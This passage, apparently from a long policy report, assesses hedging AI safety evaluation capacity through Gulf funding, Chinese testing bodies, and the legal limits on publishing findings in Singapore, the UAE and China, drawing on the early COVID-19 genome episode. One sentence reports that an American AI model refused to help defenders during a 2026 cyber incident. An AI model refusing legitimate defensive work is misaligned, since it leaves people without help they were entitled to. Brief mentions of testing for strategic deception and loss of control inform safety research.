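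In the worked example, the danger of war need only raise the Gulf site's own chance of closing from 0.2 to 0.3 to cancel its advantage, because the chance of losing both sites then rises to 0.195, the same as with two democracies. But the war also strengthened the UAE's claim to American chips. If that cut the share of American shocks that reach the Gulf from 50 to 40 per cent, the chance of losing both sites would fall to 0.174. A sponsor could reduce the physical risk by keeping the data and computers elsewhere, as Amazon's customers now do, but the Gulf would then contribute little except money.

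### Using Gulf money elsewhere

Gulf governments could pay for safety work without hosting any of it. A $250 million endowment that paid out 4 per cent a year would provide $10 million annually, equal to the American centre's budget. Soliman puts the cost of one gigawatt of computing capacity at $30 billion to $50 billion, so the endowment would cost less than 1 per cent as much.

Gulf companies already own computers abroad. According to The National (2026), Core42 has more than tripled its US data-centre capacity to 60 megawatts, and has a European headquarters in Dublin and facilities in France and Italy. A Gulf government could pay for a safety team to use the European machines, which would keep the work out of range of the war without requiring anyone to move to Abu Dhabi. The American machines would be less useful because they would be under the same government as the institute that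 had just closed.

How the donor gives the money matters more than how much it gives. With a yearly grant, the team would still depend on a ruler who could end the funding at any time. An endowment would avoid this if the donor paid it in full at the start and handed control to independent trustees in a third country. A reserve fund that paid out only after a closure at home would come close to a strict hedge. Either arrangement would require the donor to give up control, but Gulf governments have mostly invested in AI to build domestic industries and win favour in Washington.

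Gulf wealth is also partly exposed to the risks at home. The war has tightened Gulf budgets, and MGX owns stakes in OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI, so it would lose money if American AI companies fell in value. The AI safety field expects much of its new funding to come from employees of those companies. Gulf money would still diversify that funding, because oil and gas revenue does not depend on the companies' share prices.

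So far there is little sign that such money is available. In September 2026 the Emirates Foundation signed an agreement in New York with an organisation called Responsible AI. *Emirates Foundation links up with Responsible AI to harness the tech* (Al Mahmoud, 2026) describes the agreement as part of a UAE-led push for philanthropic AI. The discussion after the signing was about philanthropy and inclusive growth, which have little to do with testing models for dangerous abilities.

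Recipients might also turn the money down, much as Texas A&M University chose to leave Qatar against its funder's wishes. Apart from the ethics of taking the money, an American safety group with Emirati funding would probably face questions from the same senators who object to the chip deal. If it gave the money back under pressure, it would lose the funding in the kind of political shock the funding was meant to protect against. A group based in Geneva or Singapore would be less exposed to that pressure.

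## China as a host

China is the only one of the four candidates whose companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba and Zhipu, train models close to the frontier. Chinese researchers, state testers and standards committees already work on severe risks, so nobody needs to found a safety institute there, and the government would probably not let a foreigner do so. A Western sponsor's practical options are to support the existing work, cooperate with it or stay away.

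Placing capacity in Singapore or Abu Dhabi would create a site that would not otherwise exist, but Chinese safety bodies would survive a closure in Washington with or without Western help. A sponsor can therefore mainly affect how usable their work is. Suppose the home site has a 0.3 chance of closing and the Chinese work, independently, has a 0.9 chance of surviving. Each 0.1 increase in the chance that the surviving work is usable then lowers the chance of having no usable site by 0.027.

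Safety work in China is valuable even if no safety programs close in the West. The Carnegie Endowment (2026), a Washington think tank, points out that people can misuse a model to cause catastrophic harm anywhere, whether its developer is in San Francisco or Shenzhen. The early case for a hub in Singapore also did not depend on closures in the West.

### The China AI Safety and Development Association

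A group of Chinese institutions launched the China AI Safety and Development Association (CnAISDA) in February 2025, on the sidelines of the Paris AI summit, and called it China's version of an AI safety institute. *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety* (Singer, Elmgren and Guest, 2025), which draws on dozens of interviews and hundreds of Chinese-language documents, concludes that CnAISDA mainly represented China abroad and also advised the government. Unlike the British and American institutes, CnAISDA did no testing of its own.

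*Is China Serious About AI Safety?*, a later AI Frontiers article by the same researchers, reported that CnAISDA had no dedicated staff or budget and no Chinese-language website. The last word of its Chinese name means "network", which describes it better than "association". It uses the address and telephone number of Tsinghua University in Beijing, and its other members include the Shanghai AI Laboratory and the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence. An official from the state planning commission has confirmed that the government backs it, but its exact relationship with the government is unclear.

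The people involved are more impressive than the organisation. They include Fu Ying, a former vice foreign minister; Andrew Yao, the only Chinese winner of the Turing Award; and Xue Lan, who advises the State Council, China's cabinet. Singer and colleagues think the network structure let the government promote such people without choosing among rival institutions.

CnAISDA hosted the first plenary session on safety at Shanghai's World AI Conference in July 2025, according to Concordia AI's *Special Edition*. It was still a network a year later. *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026*, by four China specialists (Graylin, Triolo and colleagues, 2026), describes a growing group of laboratories, institutes and standards bodies that share the safety work, with CnAISDA as one part of it. Triolo thinks foreigners were probably asking the wrong question when they kept asking where China's safety institute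 was.

CnAISDA is a network, which makes it hard to close in one decision. If the government abolished it, the testers would still have their jobs and computers. But every member also has other work, so any of them could drop safety research without announcing it, and a foreign partner might take a year to notice.

### Who tests Chinese models

Four bodies do most of the work that a foreign partner could use.

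| Body | What it is | Whose models it tests |
|---|---|---|
| Shanghai AI Laboratory | State-backed laboratory that also trains models | Its own and other developers', Chinese and foreign |
| China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT) | Research institute under the industry ministry | Those that companies register |
| TC260 | National standards committee | None, since it writes standards |
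| Concordia AI | Non-governmental safety organisation in Beijing | Leading models, Chinese and foreign |

The Shanghai AI Laboratory is the most technically capable of them. In July 2025 it published a Frontier AI Risk Management Framework with Concordia AI. The framework sets a yellow line as an early warning and a red line beyond which a developer should suspend development or release. In the first round of tests, no model crossed a red line. Most were in the yellow zone for persuasion and manipulation, and the researchers could not rule out the same for help with biological and chemical weapons.

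According to AI Frontiers, the tests covered risks that Chinese evaluators had largely ignored until then, such as strategic deception, and used methods close to American and British ones. The laboratory used Inspect, the British institute's testing software. The mildest form of placement, a shared method, had therefore already reached China without any foreign grant or office. If the British institute closed, people in Shanghai would still know how to use part of its toolkit.

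The laboratory also runs OpenCompass, a testing platform with hundreds of benchmarks. Triolo argues that training its own models has taught the laboratory things that outside testers rarely learn. But this also means it may end up judging its competitors. Triolo found little public evidence that the laboratory can demand access to unreleased models from companies such as Alibaba or DeepSeek, or that its findings affect whether regulators approve a model. The American centre also relies on voluntary access, but it doesn't sell or train models.

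CAICT's tests are closer to a certification scheme. ChinAI, a newsletter that translates Chinese writing on AI, describes the first round of 2026. CAICT invited companies to register their models, planned the tests for June and July, and promised to issue certificates and publish the results. The benchmark's five categories include the security of coding models and of the platforms that run AI. Companies that expect to do badly can presumably choose not to register.

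CAICT has been paying more attention to severe risks, though it started with little. In November 2025 it published security tests of 15 open-source coding models from Alibaba, DeepSeek and Zhipu. In a report from the same time, summarised in Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #24*, CAICT acknowledged that foreign evaluations focus on frontier risks and malicious intentions, while Chinese ones focus on compliance with domestic laws, policies and values. Version 2.0 of CAICT's benchmark now includes frontier risks, according to Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #26*.

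TC260, the standards committee, has set up an AI safety working group. Its practical work has concentrated on agents. After the agent program OpenClaw spread quickly in China, the committee drafted a guide to installing, using and removing it safely. Concordia AI's *China bans AI partners for minors and lays out AI agent threats* describes a 90-page standards report that lists 11 threats from agents and proposes eight standards. Severe risks have received less attention. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #23* noted that an emergency response standard from late 2025 barely mentioned them. In September 2026 TC260 released the third version of its safety governance framework. These documents are formally voluntary, but regulators have used the committee's earlier chatbot requirements when deciding which chatbots to approve.

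Concordia AI is the easiest of the four for an outsider to check, because it publishes in English and reports bad news. It released its 2026 report on the state of AI safety in China on 14 July and the second version of its risk-monitoring platform on 19 July. The platform's results have changed quickly, according to the archive of Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China*. In May the platform's quarterly report found that safeguards against misuse were improving while safety against loss of control had stagnated. By August its risk indices had risen severalfold, and several models had crossed a key threshold.

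A team in London or Singapore can also test many of the best Chinese models without involving anyone in China, because the developers publish the weights. In the report by Graylin and colleagues, Kristy Loke recounts that defenders used Zhipu's GLM-5.2 during a July 2026 cyber incident involving an OpenAI model, after an American model refused to help. This option depends on Chinese policy. China introduced new export controls on AI in the autumn, but Concordia AI expects open-weight releases to continue. Testing unreleased models, or persuading a developer to delay a release, would still require a relationship with people in China.

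### Whether developers do more than comply

Two of the specialists came back from Shanghai with different impressions. Alvin Wang Graylin found that the leading companies generally treat safety as compliance with rules they already find burdensome, and give little priority to loss of control. Graylin also reports that regulators care mostly about information control. Triolo described a "major evolution" in thinking since the previous year. A leading safety researcher joked that President Xi Jinping's remarks on safety at the opening "could have been written by me".

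Both accounts can be right, because Graylin was mostly describing companies and regulators, while Triolo was mostly describing research institutes. A sponsor should give more weight to Triolo's account if it needs colleagues to develop tests with, and to Graylin's if it needs developers to act on the results.

The companies' record on voluntary promises supports Graylin. Seventeen of them, including DeepSeek, Alibaba and Tencent, signed safety commitments in December 2024. DeepSeek was missing when CnAISDA presented a slightly expanded version of the commitments in summer 2025. AI Frontiers found that no Chinese signatory of the 2024 Seoul commitments had fulfilled them, although compliance elsewhere was also patchy.

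Some developers have done more on safety since the July conference. Concordia AI has reported a staged release of Zhipu's GLM-5.3, a new safety department at ByteDance and limits on the hacking capabilities of Moonshot's Kimi. In September, the AI regulator also warned about loss of control and biological risks, which was unexpected given Graylin's account.

Safety work done to satisfy Chinese regulators is useful as a hedge because it doesn't depend on Washington. An engineer at Alibaba who tests a model because Chinese rules require it will keep doing so after an American institute closes. But the work will last only as long as the rules do, and few people in China could block a decision to relax them.

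Several people in Shanghai told Graylin that American chip controls make Chinese models less safe, because companies short of computing power test less thoroughly. That may be true at the margin, but Chinese companies want the chips mainly to train and sell models, and nothing would oblige them to use extra chips for testing. If the United States traded chips for safety commitments, it also could not take the chips back when a company broke its promise.

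### The World AI Cooperation Organization

China's newest institution is the World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO), an international body with headquarters in Shanghai. On 16 July 2026, the day before the Shanghai conference opened, 29 countries signed its founding agreement. António Guterres, the UN secretary-general, attended the signing. No major Western democracy joined. Graylin and colleagues list Russia, Pakistan, Indonesia, Brazil, Serbia and Cuba among the reported members.

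WAICO's purpose is to help developing countries use AI. Xi promised 5,000 training places over five years and cooperation centres for South-east Asia and Africa. The organisation had no substantive work programme when Graylin wrote, and nothing announced at its founding gave it the job of testing models or setting limits on them. For now, it could not replace any of the safety work that Western institutes do.

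Graylin thinks China intends the new body, WAICO, to be a rival that sets standards before the United Nations agrees on any, but expects it will mostly be a useful supplement to the UN's own plans for training and affordable computing power. Graylin recommends that outsiders seek observer status and take part in any work on evaluation standards. In Shanghai, several people suggested, unprompted, an international standard for safety evaluation modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency.

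WAICO can bring countries together, but a Western government that lost its own institute could not use it to convene its allies. It might be the best available forum for persuading Pakistan or Kazakhstan to adopt a common way of reporting AI incidents.

### Whether Chinese safety work follows American policy

Over the past two years, Chinese safety work has grown while American policy has retreated. CnAISDA began in the same month that JD Vance warned Europeans in Paris against too much caution. The Shanghai laboratory published its framework the month after Howard Lutnick renamed the American institute, and Chinese testers added frontier risks to their tests while the American centre changed directors. On this evidence, the correlation between Chinese safety work and American policy looks low, and perhaps negative.

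The American retreat did not cause the growth, however. Concordia AI's *The State of AI Safety in China* (2024) had already counted nearly 15 Chinese papers a month on frontier safety in the six months before May 2024, many of them from 11 research groups. That July, the Communist Party's leadership called for a system to supervise AI safety. Chinese policy seems to have developed independently of American policy, as a second site requires. But two years is a short time, and Chinese models also became much more capable during those years, which gave everyone more to worry about.

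Rivalry links AI safety policy in the United States and China, because each government can point to the other as a reason not to slow down. When Trump and Xi met in Washington in September, Trump was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership, according to *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Scott Bessent, the US treasury secretary, had said earlier in the year that the United States could hold talks on AI with China because "we are in the lead". ORF Middle East's *Chips Without Architecture* infers that such cooperation depends on the two countries' relative position. If Chinese models caught up, American officials might lose interest in the talks and weaken safety rules at home, and Chinese officials might relax theirs in response.

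Diplomacy, however, gives China a reason to take up AI safety when the United States drops it, because doing so can win goodwill. EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026) reported that at their November meeting Trump opposed global rules on AI while Xi called for coordination on safety. This is the closest thing in the debate to a strict hedge, because the Chinese side gains from the American loss, but it favours the outward-facing part of Chinese safety work. Singer and colleagues think the government backed CnAISDA mostly because it wanted a part in global discussions, and a government that wants standing abroad is more likely to produce speeches and conferences than a team that can stop a release.

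Like the Gulf states, China relies on American chips, though it is far less exposed to an American decision than they are. It has its own chips, but people at the Shanghai conference described Huawei's as about two generations behind. Graylin reports that Chinese companies still train their best models largely on advanced Nvidia hardware, which they use through partners abroad. In November the US Commerce Department restricted renting such hardware in foreign data centres. This will hurt developers more than testers, who need less computing power and can run many tests on Chinese chips.

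Rivalry probably mainly affects how usable the Chinese site would be, which depends on why the home site closed. If an American institute closed through neglect, its former staff could go on reading Chinese research and writing papers with Chinese colleagues, but the same contacts might end their careers if the government had closed the institute in order to race China.

Suppose usability is 0.6 after a closure caused by neglect and 0.2 after one caused by rivalry, and that each causes half of all closures. With the earlier chances of 0.3 and 0.9, the chance of having no usable site is 0.192, almost the same as the 0.195 for two democracies. That chance rises to 0.219 if rivalry causes three-quarters of closures and falls to 0.165 if it causes a quarter.

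A sponsor does not have to choose between China and a second democracy, though, because the Chinese bodies exist whether or not it funds them. With sites in two democracies, the chance of having nothing usable is 0.195. Counting Chinese work as well would lower that to about 0.125, if the work had the same 0.9 chance of surviving and an average usability of 0.4. The sponsor could spend its money in Ottawa or Tokyo and stay in touch with the Chinese bodies.

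### What Trump and Xi agreed in the autumn

Official contact between the United States and China on AI safety has been unstable. Biden administration officials pressed for talks, but China at first rebuffed them, partly because it resented US chip controls, according to ChinaTalk's *Xi-Trump to talk AI Safety, Huh?*. The two governments met in Geneva in May 2024. The Americans brought technical experts to discuss extreme risks, while the Chinese sent diplomats who wanted the controls lifted, according to the Carnegie Endowment. The meeting achieved little, and nothing further happened for two years.

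Trump and Xi agreed to resume the dialogue in Beijing in May 2026, which Concordia AI's *China-US launch AI dialogue. Chinese experts are cautiously optimistic* (2026) called the end of a freeze. In Washington in September, they set up a channel through which each side could alert the other to AI incidents. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reported no major breakthroughs but quoted analysts who valued the new working groups as a way to stop disputes escalating. The two governments used different names for the talks, with the US choosing "Super Intelligence Dialogue", after Trump's preferred term.

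The third meeting took place in Shenzhen on 19 November. The next day, Bessent said both leaders had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, and that no major military operation should start without a human involved (AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026)). The account from China's state news agency, Xinhua, is vaguer. It reports that Xi called for coordination against AI's security risks and for AI to remain under human control, but it doesn't mention a military agreement (Xiong's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026)).

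Udinmwen's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (2026) reports that neither side has explained how the military understanding will work. Two days before the Shenzhen meeting, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) found no public statement of who would staff the incident channel or what would happen after an alert.

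The most useful promise for safety institutes was Bessent's statement before the trip that he expected the two countries to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release. Such an exchange appears in neither his account of the meeting nor Xinhua's, but if it happens it would give researchers on both sides an officially approved way to talk. It would need an American partner, and the obvious one is the centre that has no permanent head. If that centre closed, the Chinese testers would lose their counterparts. An intergovernmental channel can therefore reduce risk while both sides maintain it, but it is a poor backup for either side.

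Diplomacy that week did little to restrain US competition with China over AI. The Commerce Department tightened the chip controls three days before the leaders met, and on his return Bessent called Chinese models "dangerous" and said American laboratories had to stay ahead. Trump and Xi are due to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December.

### Whether foreign money would backfire

Chinese safety researchers have influence because officials regard them as loyal advisers with useful expertise. Foreign money could damage that reputation. Many Western supporters of AI safety, including Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, also want to keep advanced chips out of China. A Chinese security official could conclude from a grant by such people that "safety" was a foreign plan to slow the country down, and might close the organisation that took the money. A worse outcome would be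 for officials to become suspicious of all AI safety work, including at universities that had never received foreign money.

Even a small risk of a crackdown could outweigh the benefit of foreign funding, because China already has a good deal of safety capacity to lose. Suppose a foreign grant would increase that capacity by 5 per cent, but might provoke a crackdown that cancelled the grant and halved existing capacity. The grant does harm on average if the chance of a crackdown is above about 9 per cent. A grant to start safety work in a country that has none would not endanger existing work there.

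One reply is that the Chinese government has invited foreign involvement. It backed CnAISDA to give China a voice in international discussions, and in July Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian AI pioneer, joined Zhou Bowen, the director of the Shanghai laboratory, and Xue Lan at Concordia AI's forum in Shanghai. This is good evidence that officials tolerate contact with foreigners, but weaker evidence that they would tolerate foreign funding, because funding creates more dependence than a panel discussion.

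China has allowed some foreign-funded work to continue and shut down other work. Energy Foundation China, which gets much of its money from American foundations, has supported work on clean energy from an office in Beijing since 1999, supervised by the state planning commission. The authorities ordered Zhongze, a women's legal aid centre in Beijing that had received money from the Ford Foundation, to close in 2016 after two decades of work. The government wanted help with clean energy but came to see independent legal activism as a threat. AI safety is currently closer to clean energy, since the president talks about it publicly. But it has much more to do with national security, and the government's view of a topic can change quickly.

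American politics could cause as much trouble as Chinese politics. In March 2025 the US government put the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, a CnAISDA member, on its Entity List, which restricts the transfer of American technology to it. According to AI Frontiers, the listing does not forbid all contact, but its limits are unclear enough to scare people off. Later that year Republican senators held a hearing at which they accused Energy Foundation China of serving Chinese interests in the United States. A Western funder who supported work in China as a hedge against political risk at home might therefore increase that risk.

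Supporters of funding can answer that refusing all grants also does harm. The state pays for its own laboratories, but an independent group that publishes awkward results may have few domestic donors. If foreign donors withdrew, mainly the work the government likes best would survive. This is a serious argument for funding groups such as Concordia AI, but they also have the least protection if officials turn against foreign money. Their judgement of the risk should count for more than a donor's, because they would bear most of the consequences.

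Money is probably the wrong thing to offer the larger bodies. The Shanghai laboratory could use Inspect without a grant because the British institute had published it. Western institutes could publish more of their harmless tools, translate Chinese results, and invite Chinese testers to joint exercises in Singapore, with each side covering its own costs. Chinese law and security rules on both sides would limit what they could exchange, but there would be no foreign payments for officials in Beijing or Washington to investigate.

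## State control over what safety bodies may study and publish

A safety institute can outlast a closure at home and still be useless if officials decide which of its findings anyone may read. Five questions give a rough measure of how well a body could resist that:

1. Who appoints its head?
2. Who pays for it?
3. Who may veto publication?
4. Who can compel it to hand over data, or its staff to talk?
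5. Who can leave, and take what they know with them?

A government that controls an institute's director and budget can redirect its work over several months, and outsiders have some chance of noticing. A veto on publication takes effect the same day, and outsiders may never learn of it. But if staff can resign and talk, a veto may only delay the findings becoming public, so that freedom protects findings even when nobody uses it.

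### What Chinese law allows

China's police ministry was the main drafter of the country's law on overseas non-governmental organisations, which took effect in January 2017, according to NPC Observer's *Foreign NGO Law*. ChinaFile's *What is the Foreign NGO Law* explains that the law covers foreign foundations and think tanks but exempts universities and other academic organisations that cooperate with Chinese counterparts. An American safety non-profit would therefore need police approval to open a Beijing office, but a British university could write a paper with Tsinghua without registering.

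A foreign group needs the consent of an approved Chinese supervisory body before it can register, according to China Development Brief's *English Translation of China’s New Law on Overseas NGOs*. China Justice Observer explains that a foreign group must either register or file its temporary activities with the authorities before it can work in China or pay anyone else to work there, and that no foreign group may fund political activities. ICNL, an American organisation that tracks non-profit law, says officials have broad discretion to refuse registration, inspect a group and intervene in its internal affairs.

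China's foreign NGO law is less restrictive in practice than on paper. *Enforcing Boundaries* (Ye and Heiss, 2023) notes that research on such laws keeps finding a gap between the text and its enforcement. Morgan Lewis' *Navigating the Evolving Foreign NGO Regulatory Landscape in China* (2026) counts 728 registered offices in March 2026. Foreign groups opened 62 of them in 2025, the most in five years, and parts of Shanghai now offer faster registration. A foreign safety group could probably register, but it would then need to keep its supervisor satisfied.

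State influence over Chinese organisations is harder to judge from their legal form. *Unpacking the State-Private Nexus in China's AI Development Path* (Cheng and Lim, 2025) found that the state usually holds minority stakes in private AI companies and leaves daily management to the founders, but also uses board seats and preferred shares to influence strategy. *China's Artificial Intelligence Industry Alliance* (Luong and Arnold, 2021) examined a body that called itself company-led. Companies made up 511 of its 567 listed members, but state-owned enterprises and government bodies held nearly half of the top-tier seats. A sponsor can therefore learn more about who runs a Chinese partner from its board than from its membership list.

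Two other laws affect what an institute could do with its results. Under the Data Security Law of 2021, data that officials class as "important" must pass a security assessment before leaving China. The counter-espionage law, which the legislature widened in 2023, covers documents and data related to "national security and interests". The law doesn't define that phrase, which would easily cover a test showing that a Chinese model could break into power stations.

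CNA's *China arrests US scholar of Myanmar on suspicion of spying* (2026) reported that Chinese police detained Min Zin, an American who leads a think tank on Myanmar, in June 2026. The US government later designated Min Zin as wrongfully detained. The case has no known link to AI, but an evaluator considering a job in Beijing would surely think about it.

### Travel limits on Chinese AI researchers

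Chinese AI researchers have found it steadily harder to leave the country. DeepSeek staff began surrendering their passports soon after the company released its R1 model in early 2025, according to The Next Web's *China extends AI travel curbs from DeepSeek to other private firms*. By May 2026, founders, researchers and executives doing important AI work at private companies reportedly needed official approval to travel abroad (Nusca, 2026, *China restricts travel for top AI talent*). In September the authorities extended the requirement to some of their spouses and children. 黃 (2026), in *怕都跑去美國？*, a Taiwanese article relaying Bloomberg's reporting, stresses that the requirement is not a blanket ban.

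Under formal rules that followed on 15 September, officials may stop a citizen from leaving China who has broken technology-export rules in a way that endangers industrial or technological security, according to ABC News' *China can block citizens from leaving over national security* (2026). China's internet regulator said the new rules were aimed at illegal activity and would not affect ordinary travellers. A Taiwanese official quoted in Reuters' *China imposes new travel restrictions on citizens and foreigners* (2026) thought they gave legal cover to existing practice and widened officials' discretion.

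The Chinese government's controls are meant to protect trade secrets, not to restrict safety research. They can still affect safety researchers, because the people who can test a frontier model are often the people who could build one. A Chinese evaluator who wanted to present awkward results in Singapore might need permission from the officials those results embarrassed.

A site outside China that hired Chinese citizens would not fully escape these limits. Manus, an AI company with Chinese roots, had its headquarters in Singapore when Meta bought it. Chinese officials still ordered Meta to undo the purchase and, Nusca reports, blocked the co-founders from leaving China.

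### Singapore's and the UAE's laws

Singapore controls speech mostly through orders and fines. The Protection from Online Falsehoods and Manipulation Act of 2019 lets any minister order the correction or removal of a false statement of fact if the minister considers this in the public interest. The author can then appeal to the courts, and in 2021 the Court of Appeal set aside part of one order. In 2023 the government blocked East Asia Forum, a website run by academics at the Australian National University, for failing to comply fully with a correction order. The disputed article was about political scandals in Singapore, and its author taught at the National University of Singapore.

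Singapore's Foreign Interference (Countermeasures) Act of 2021 lets officials designate people or groups as politically significant, which requires them to disclose large foreign donations and foreign affiliations. Appeals go to a special tribunal, and the ordinary courts can review little beyond procedure. Testing models is unlikely to lead to designation, but a group that took American money and campaigned for a Singaporean law on AI might qualify. Even before the Act, in 2017, the government expelled Huang Jing, a professor of public policy whom it accused of working with a foreign country's intelligence agents to influence policy. Huang denied the accusation.

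For a government tester with an unpublished result, the Official Secrets Act matters more than either of these laws. In 1994 a court convicted two journalists, two private economists and a central bank official under the Act after a newspaper printed an early estimate of economic growth. The official, Tharman Shanmugaratnam, was fined S$1,500 and is now Singapore's president. The case shows that the state will prosecute people over a harmless figure, though a conviction need not end a career.

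The UAE's 2021 law on rumours and cybercrime sets a minimum prison sentence of one year for spreading false or misleading information online that contradicts official statements, and two years if this happens during a crisis or turns public opinion against the authorities. The 2023 media law requires outlets to hold licences and to respect the state's institutions and foreign relations. Federal criminal law also applies in the financial zones of Abu Dhabi and Dubai, which have English-style courts for civil and commercial disputes.

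Emirati authorities have used their powers against academics several times. In 2015 they barred Andrew Ross, a New York University professor who had studied migrant labour, from flying to the UAE, where the university has a campus. In 2017 a court sentenced the economist Nasser bin Ghaith to ten years in prison, largely for online criticism of the UAE and Egypt. In 2018 officers at Dubai airport arrested Matthew Hedges, a British doctoral student who had been interviewing people about Emirati security policy. He spent more than six months in detention, much of it in solitary confinement. A court sentenced him to life in prison for spying, and the president pardoned him a few days later. The UAE maintained that Hedges was a spy, which he and the British government denied.

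None of these cases involved testing an AI model, and most concerned politics or security. A team that measured how often a chatbot gives dangerous advice could work for years in any of the three states without trouble, but the laws would matter in the rare case that it found something a powerful official wanted to hide.

| Question | Singapore | UAE | China |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who appoints the head? | A state-funded university and a government agency, for the present institute | The government, if the institute is an agency | The state, for the main laboratories; private groups choose their own |
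| Who pays? | Mostly the state; foreign money is legal | The state or companies tied to the ruling family | Mostly the state; foreign non-profits need registration or a filing |
| Who may veto publication? | The agency, for its own results; ministers can order corrections to others' | The agency; prosecutors can pursue others | Supervising ministries, with data and secrecy laws behind them |
| Who can compel data or staff? | Police and regulators, under courts that sometimes rule against the state | Security services, with little visible check | Police and state security, with little visible check |
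| Who can leave? | Almost anyone | Most foreigners, unless the police object | Some AI staff only with permission |

### A dangerous finding about the host's own model

Suppose a British donor pays for a team of 20 testers in the host state. They find that the host's leading model, due for release in ten days, can break into a power grid's control system without human help. The developer disputes the result and wants to release the model on time.

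In Singapore the model might be SEA-LION. The government agency IMDA helps fund it and also sets policy for the national safety institute, so IMDA would have an interest in both the model and the report. It would most likely ask the developer to delay and fix the problem, because a power cut traced to a state-backed model would badly hurt a country that promotes itself as a place to test AI. If IMDA wanted the report kept quiet, a government tester who leaked it would risk prosecution. A private team such as FAR.AI's could publish. A minister who called the finding false could then order the team to carry a correction, but readers abroad would see both versions and the team could challenge the order in court.

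In the UAE, the model might come from G42, whose chairman, Sheikh Tahnoon bin Zayed, is also the country's national security adviser. Warnings to the company and to the government could therefore reach the same person. He might well act on them, since G42's own framework calls for stronger safeguards against automated cyber-attacks. If he didn't, the team would have no independent newspaper to approach and no realistic chance of winning in court. Its foreign members could fly home and publish from there, if the authorities let them leave.

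China's government might act fastest on a model with a dangerous weakness. Regulators approve chatbots before public release, so they could hold the model back without explaining why. That would reduce the danger, but testers elsewhere would learn nothing about a weakness that their own countries' models might share. China already restricts the disclosure of software flaws. Since 2021 companies have had to report flaws in their products to the industry ministry within 48 hours, and nobody may pass an undisclosed flaw to a foreign organisation other than the product's maker. When engineers at Alibaba's cloud business found a severe flaw in Log4j, a widely used piece of software, they told the American foundation that maintains it. The ministry suspended a partnership with the company for six months because it had been slow to tell the ministry as well.

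However, the Chinese evaluators Concordia AI and the Shanghai AI Laboratory have both released worrying test results, though these covered many developers at once. A report published just before a launch, finding that one national champion's model could help attack a power grid, would be a much harder test of the state's willingness to allow publication.

Suppression also makes the results that do appear less useful, because when no danger is reported, readers can't tell whether the testers found none or were kept from publishing it. Suppose a new model has a 10 per cent chance of having some dangerous ability, and a good team detects that ability 80 per cent of the time and never raises a false alarm. If the team manages to publish nine in ten such findings, readers who see no report can lower their estimate of the danger to about 3 per cent. If it publishes only three in ten, they can lower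 it only to about 8 per cent, so outsiders learn very little from the testing.

State control is less of a problem when the model is foreign. If the safety body in Washington closed, a second site would mainly examine American models, and Beijing would have no reason to hide those models' faults. Singapore and the UAE would have some reason, because their state funds own shares in the companies that make them, but a finding about Claude would still embarrass either government far less than one about its own model.

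### The first weeks of COVID-19

The Chinese state's best-documented response to an urgent scientific warning is its handling of the genome of the COVID-19 virus, which researchers needed to develop tests and vaccines.

| Date in 2020 | What happened |
|---|---|
| 2 January | Shi Zhengli's team at the Wuhan Institute of Virology decodes the whole genome |
| 3 January | The National Health Commission secretly forbids laboratories to publish about the virus without permission |
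| 5 January | Two more state laboratories have the genome by now. So does Zhang Yongzhen's in Shanghai, which warns the commission that the virus is probably infectious |
| 11 January | Zhang's colleague Edward Holmes, in Sydney, posts the genome online |
| 12 January | The three state laboratories publish theirs |
| 20 January | Officials confirm that the virus spreads between people |

Three Chinese government laboratories withheld the coronavirus genome for about a week, the Associated Press found in *China delayed releasing coronavirus information for days at start of outbreak* (2020). Kang (2021) estimates in *China Confronts COVID-19* that around 600 people were infected that week. Scientists in Bangkok had partly sequenced a virus from a sick traveller by 9 January, but could not identify it until Zhang's sequence appeared and matched theirs completely.

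Zhang had uploaded the genome to an American database on 5 January, where it waited for review. Six days later, Holmes called Zhang, who was on a plane about to leave Shanghai, and asked for permission to release it. Zhang asked for a minute to think and then agreed, according to TIME's *The Chinese Scientist Who Sequenced the First COVID-19 Genome Speaks Out*.

Accounts differ on what happened to the laboratory. Kang reported that health authorities temporarily shut it the day after the release. The Associated Press' *How the search for the origins of COVID-19 turned politically poisonous* (2024) dated the order to 6 January, the day after Zhang's warning. Zhang told TIME that there had been no prolonged closure. McCarthy and Xiong, in *This Chinese virologist shared crucial Covid-19 data. Then his research hit hurdles*, recount that he also told the journal Nature that the order only required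 new biosafety protocols. Yet Zhang wrote in an email, which Holmes later passed to the Associated Press: "They used their official power against me and our colleagues." A scientist who still works in China has good reason to be milder in public, so a foreign sponsor could not safely rely on staff there to say when they were under pressure.

Zhang, a virologist, lost a post at the national disease-control agency in September 2020. In 2024, administrators closed the laboratory, saying it was for renovation. Zhang slept outside in protest and then regained access, according to Chemistry World's *Chinese scientist who published Sars-CoV-2 genome without approval regains access to lab*. Holmes attributes all this to the release of the genome, a connection Zhang has not made publicly.

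The World Health Organization waited at least two more weeks for detailed patient data. On 2 January, state television had broadcast the punishment of eight doctors for "rumour-mongering". From 5 January, the national agency registered no new cases for almost two weeks, while hospitals filled up. Wuhan's mayor later said that local officials could disclose information only once authorised. Kang concluded that the controls had left China's own leaders poorly informed. A safety team's warning in such a system might never reach anyone able to act on it.

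The commission defended its order by saying it wanted to prevent accidents with an unknown virus and have several laboratories confirm the result. Dale Fisher, an infectious-disease specialist in Singapore who visited China for the WHO, called the delay "more like appropriate verification" and thought having a full genome by early January was outstanding. Many other governments wasted far more time after the warnings were public. But the order required laboratories to get permission even to warn of the danger, and the state laboratories published their own sequences within a day of Zhang's release.

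The genome became public because it was a short file that any competent laboratory could check, and because somebody abroad was ready to post it. The patient records stayed in hospitals and ministries. A finding about an AI model with published weights is more like the genome, since a team in London can rerun the test, while a finding about an unreleased model is more like the patient records. A sponsor could copy Zhang's precaution by having the host site deposit each severe finding with a trusted partner abroad as soon as it is confirmed, but that might be a crime under China's present export and espionage laws.

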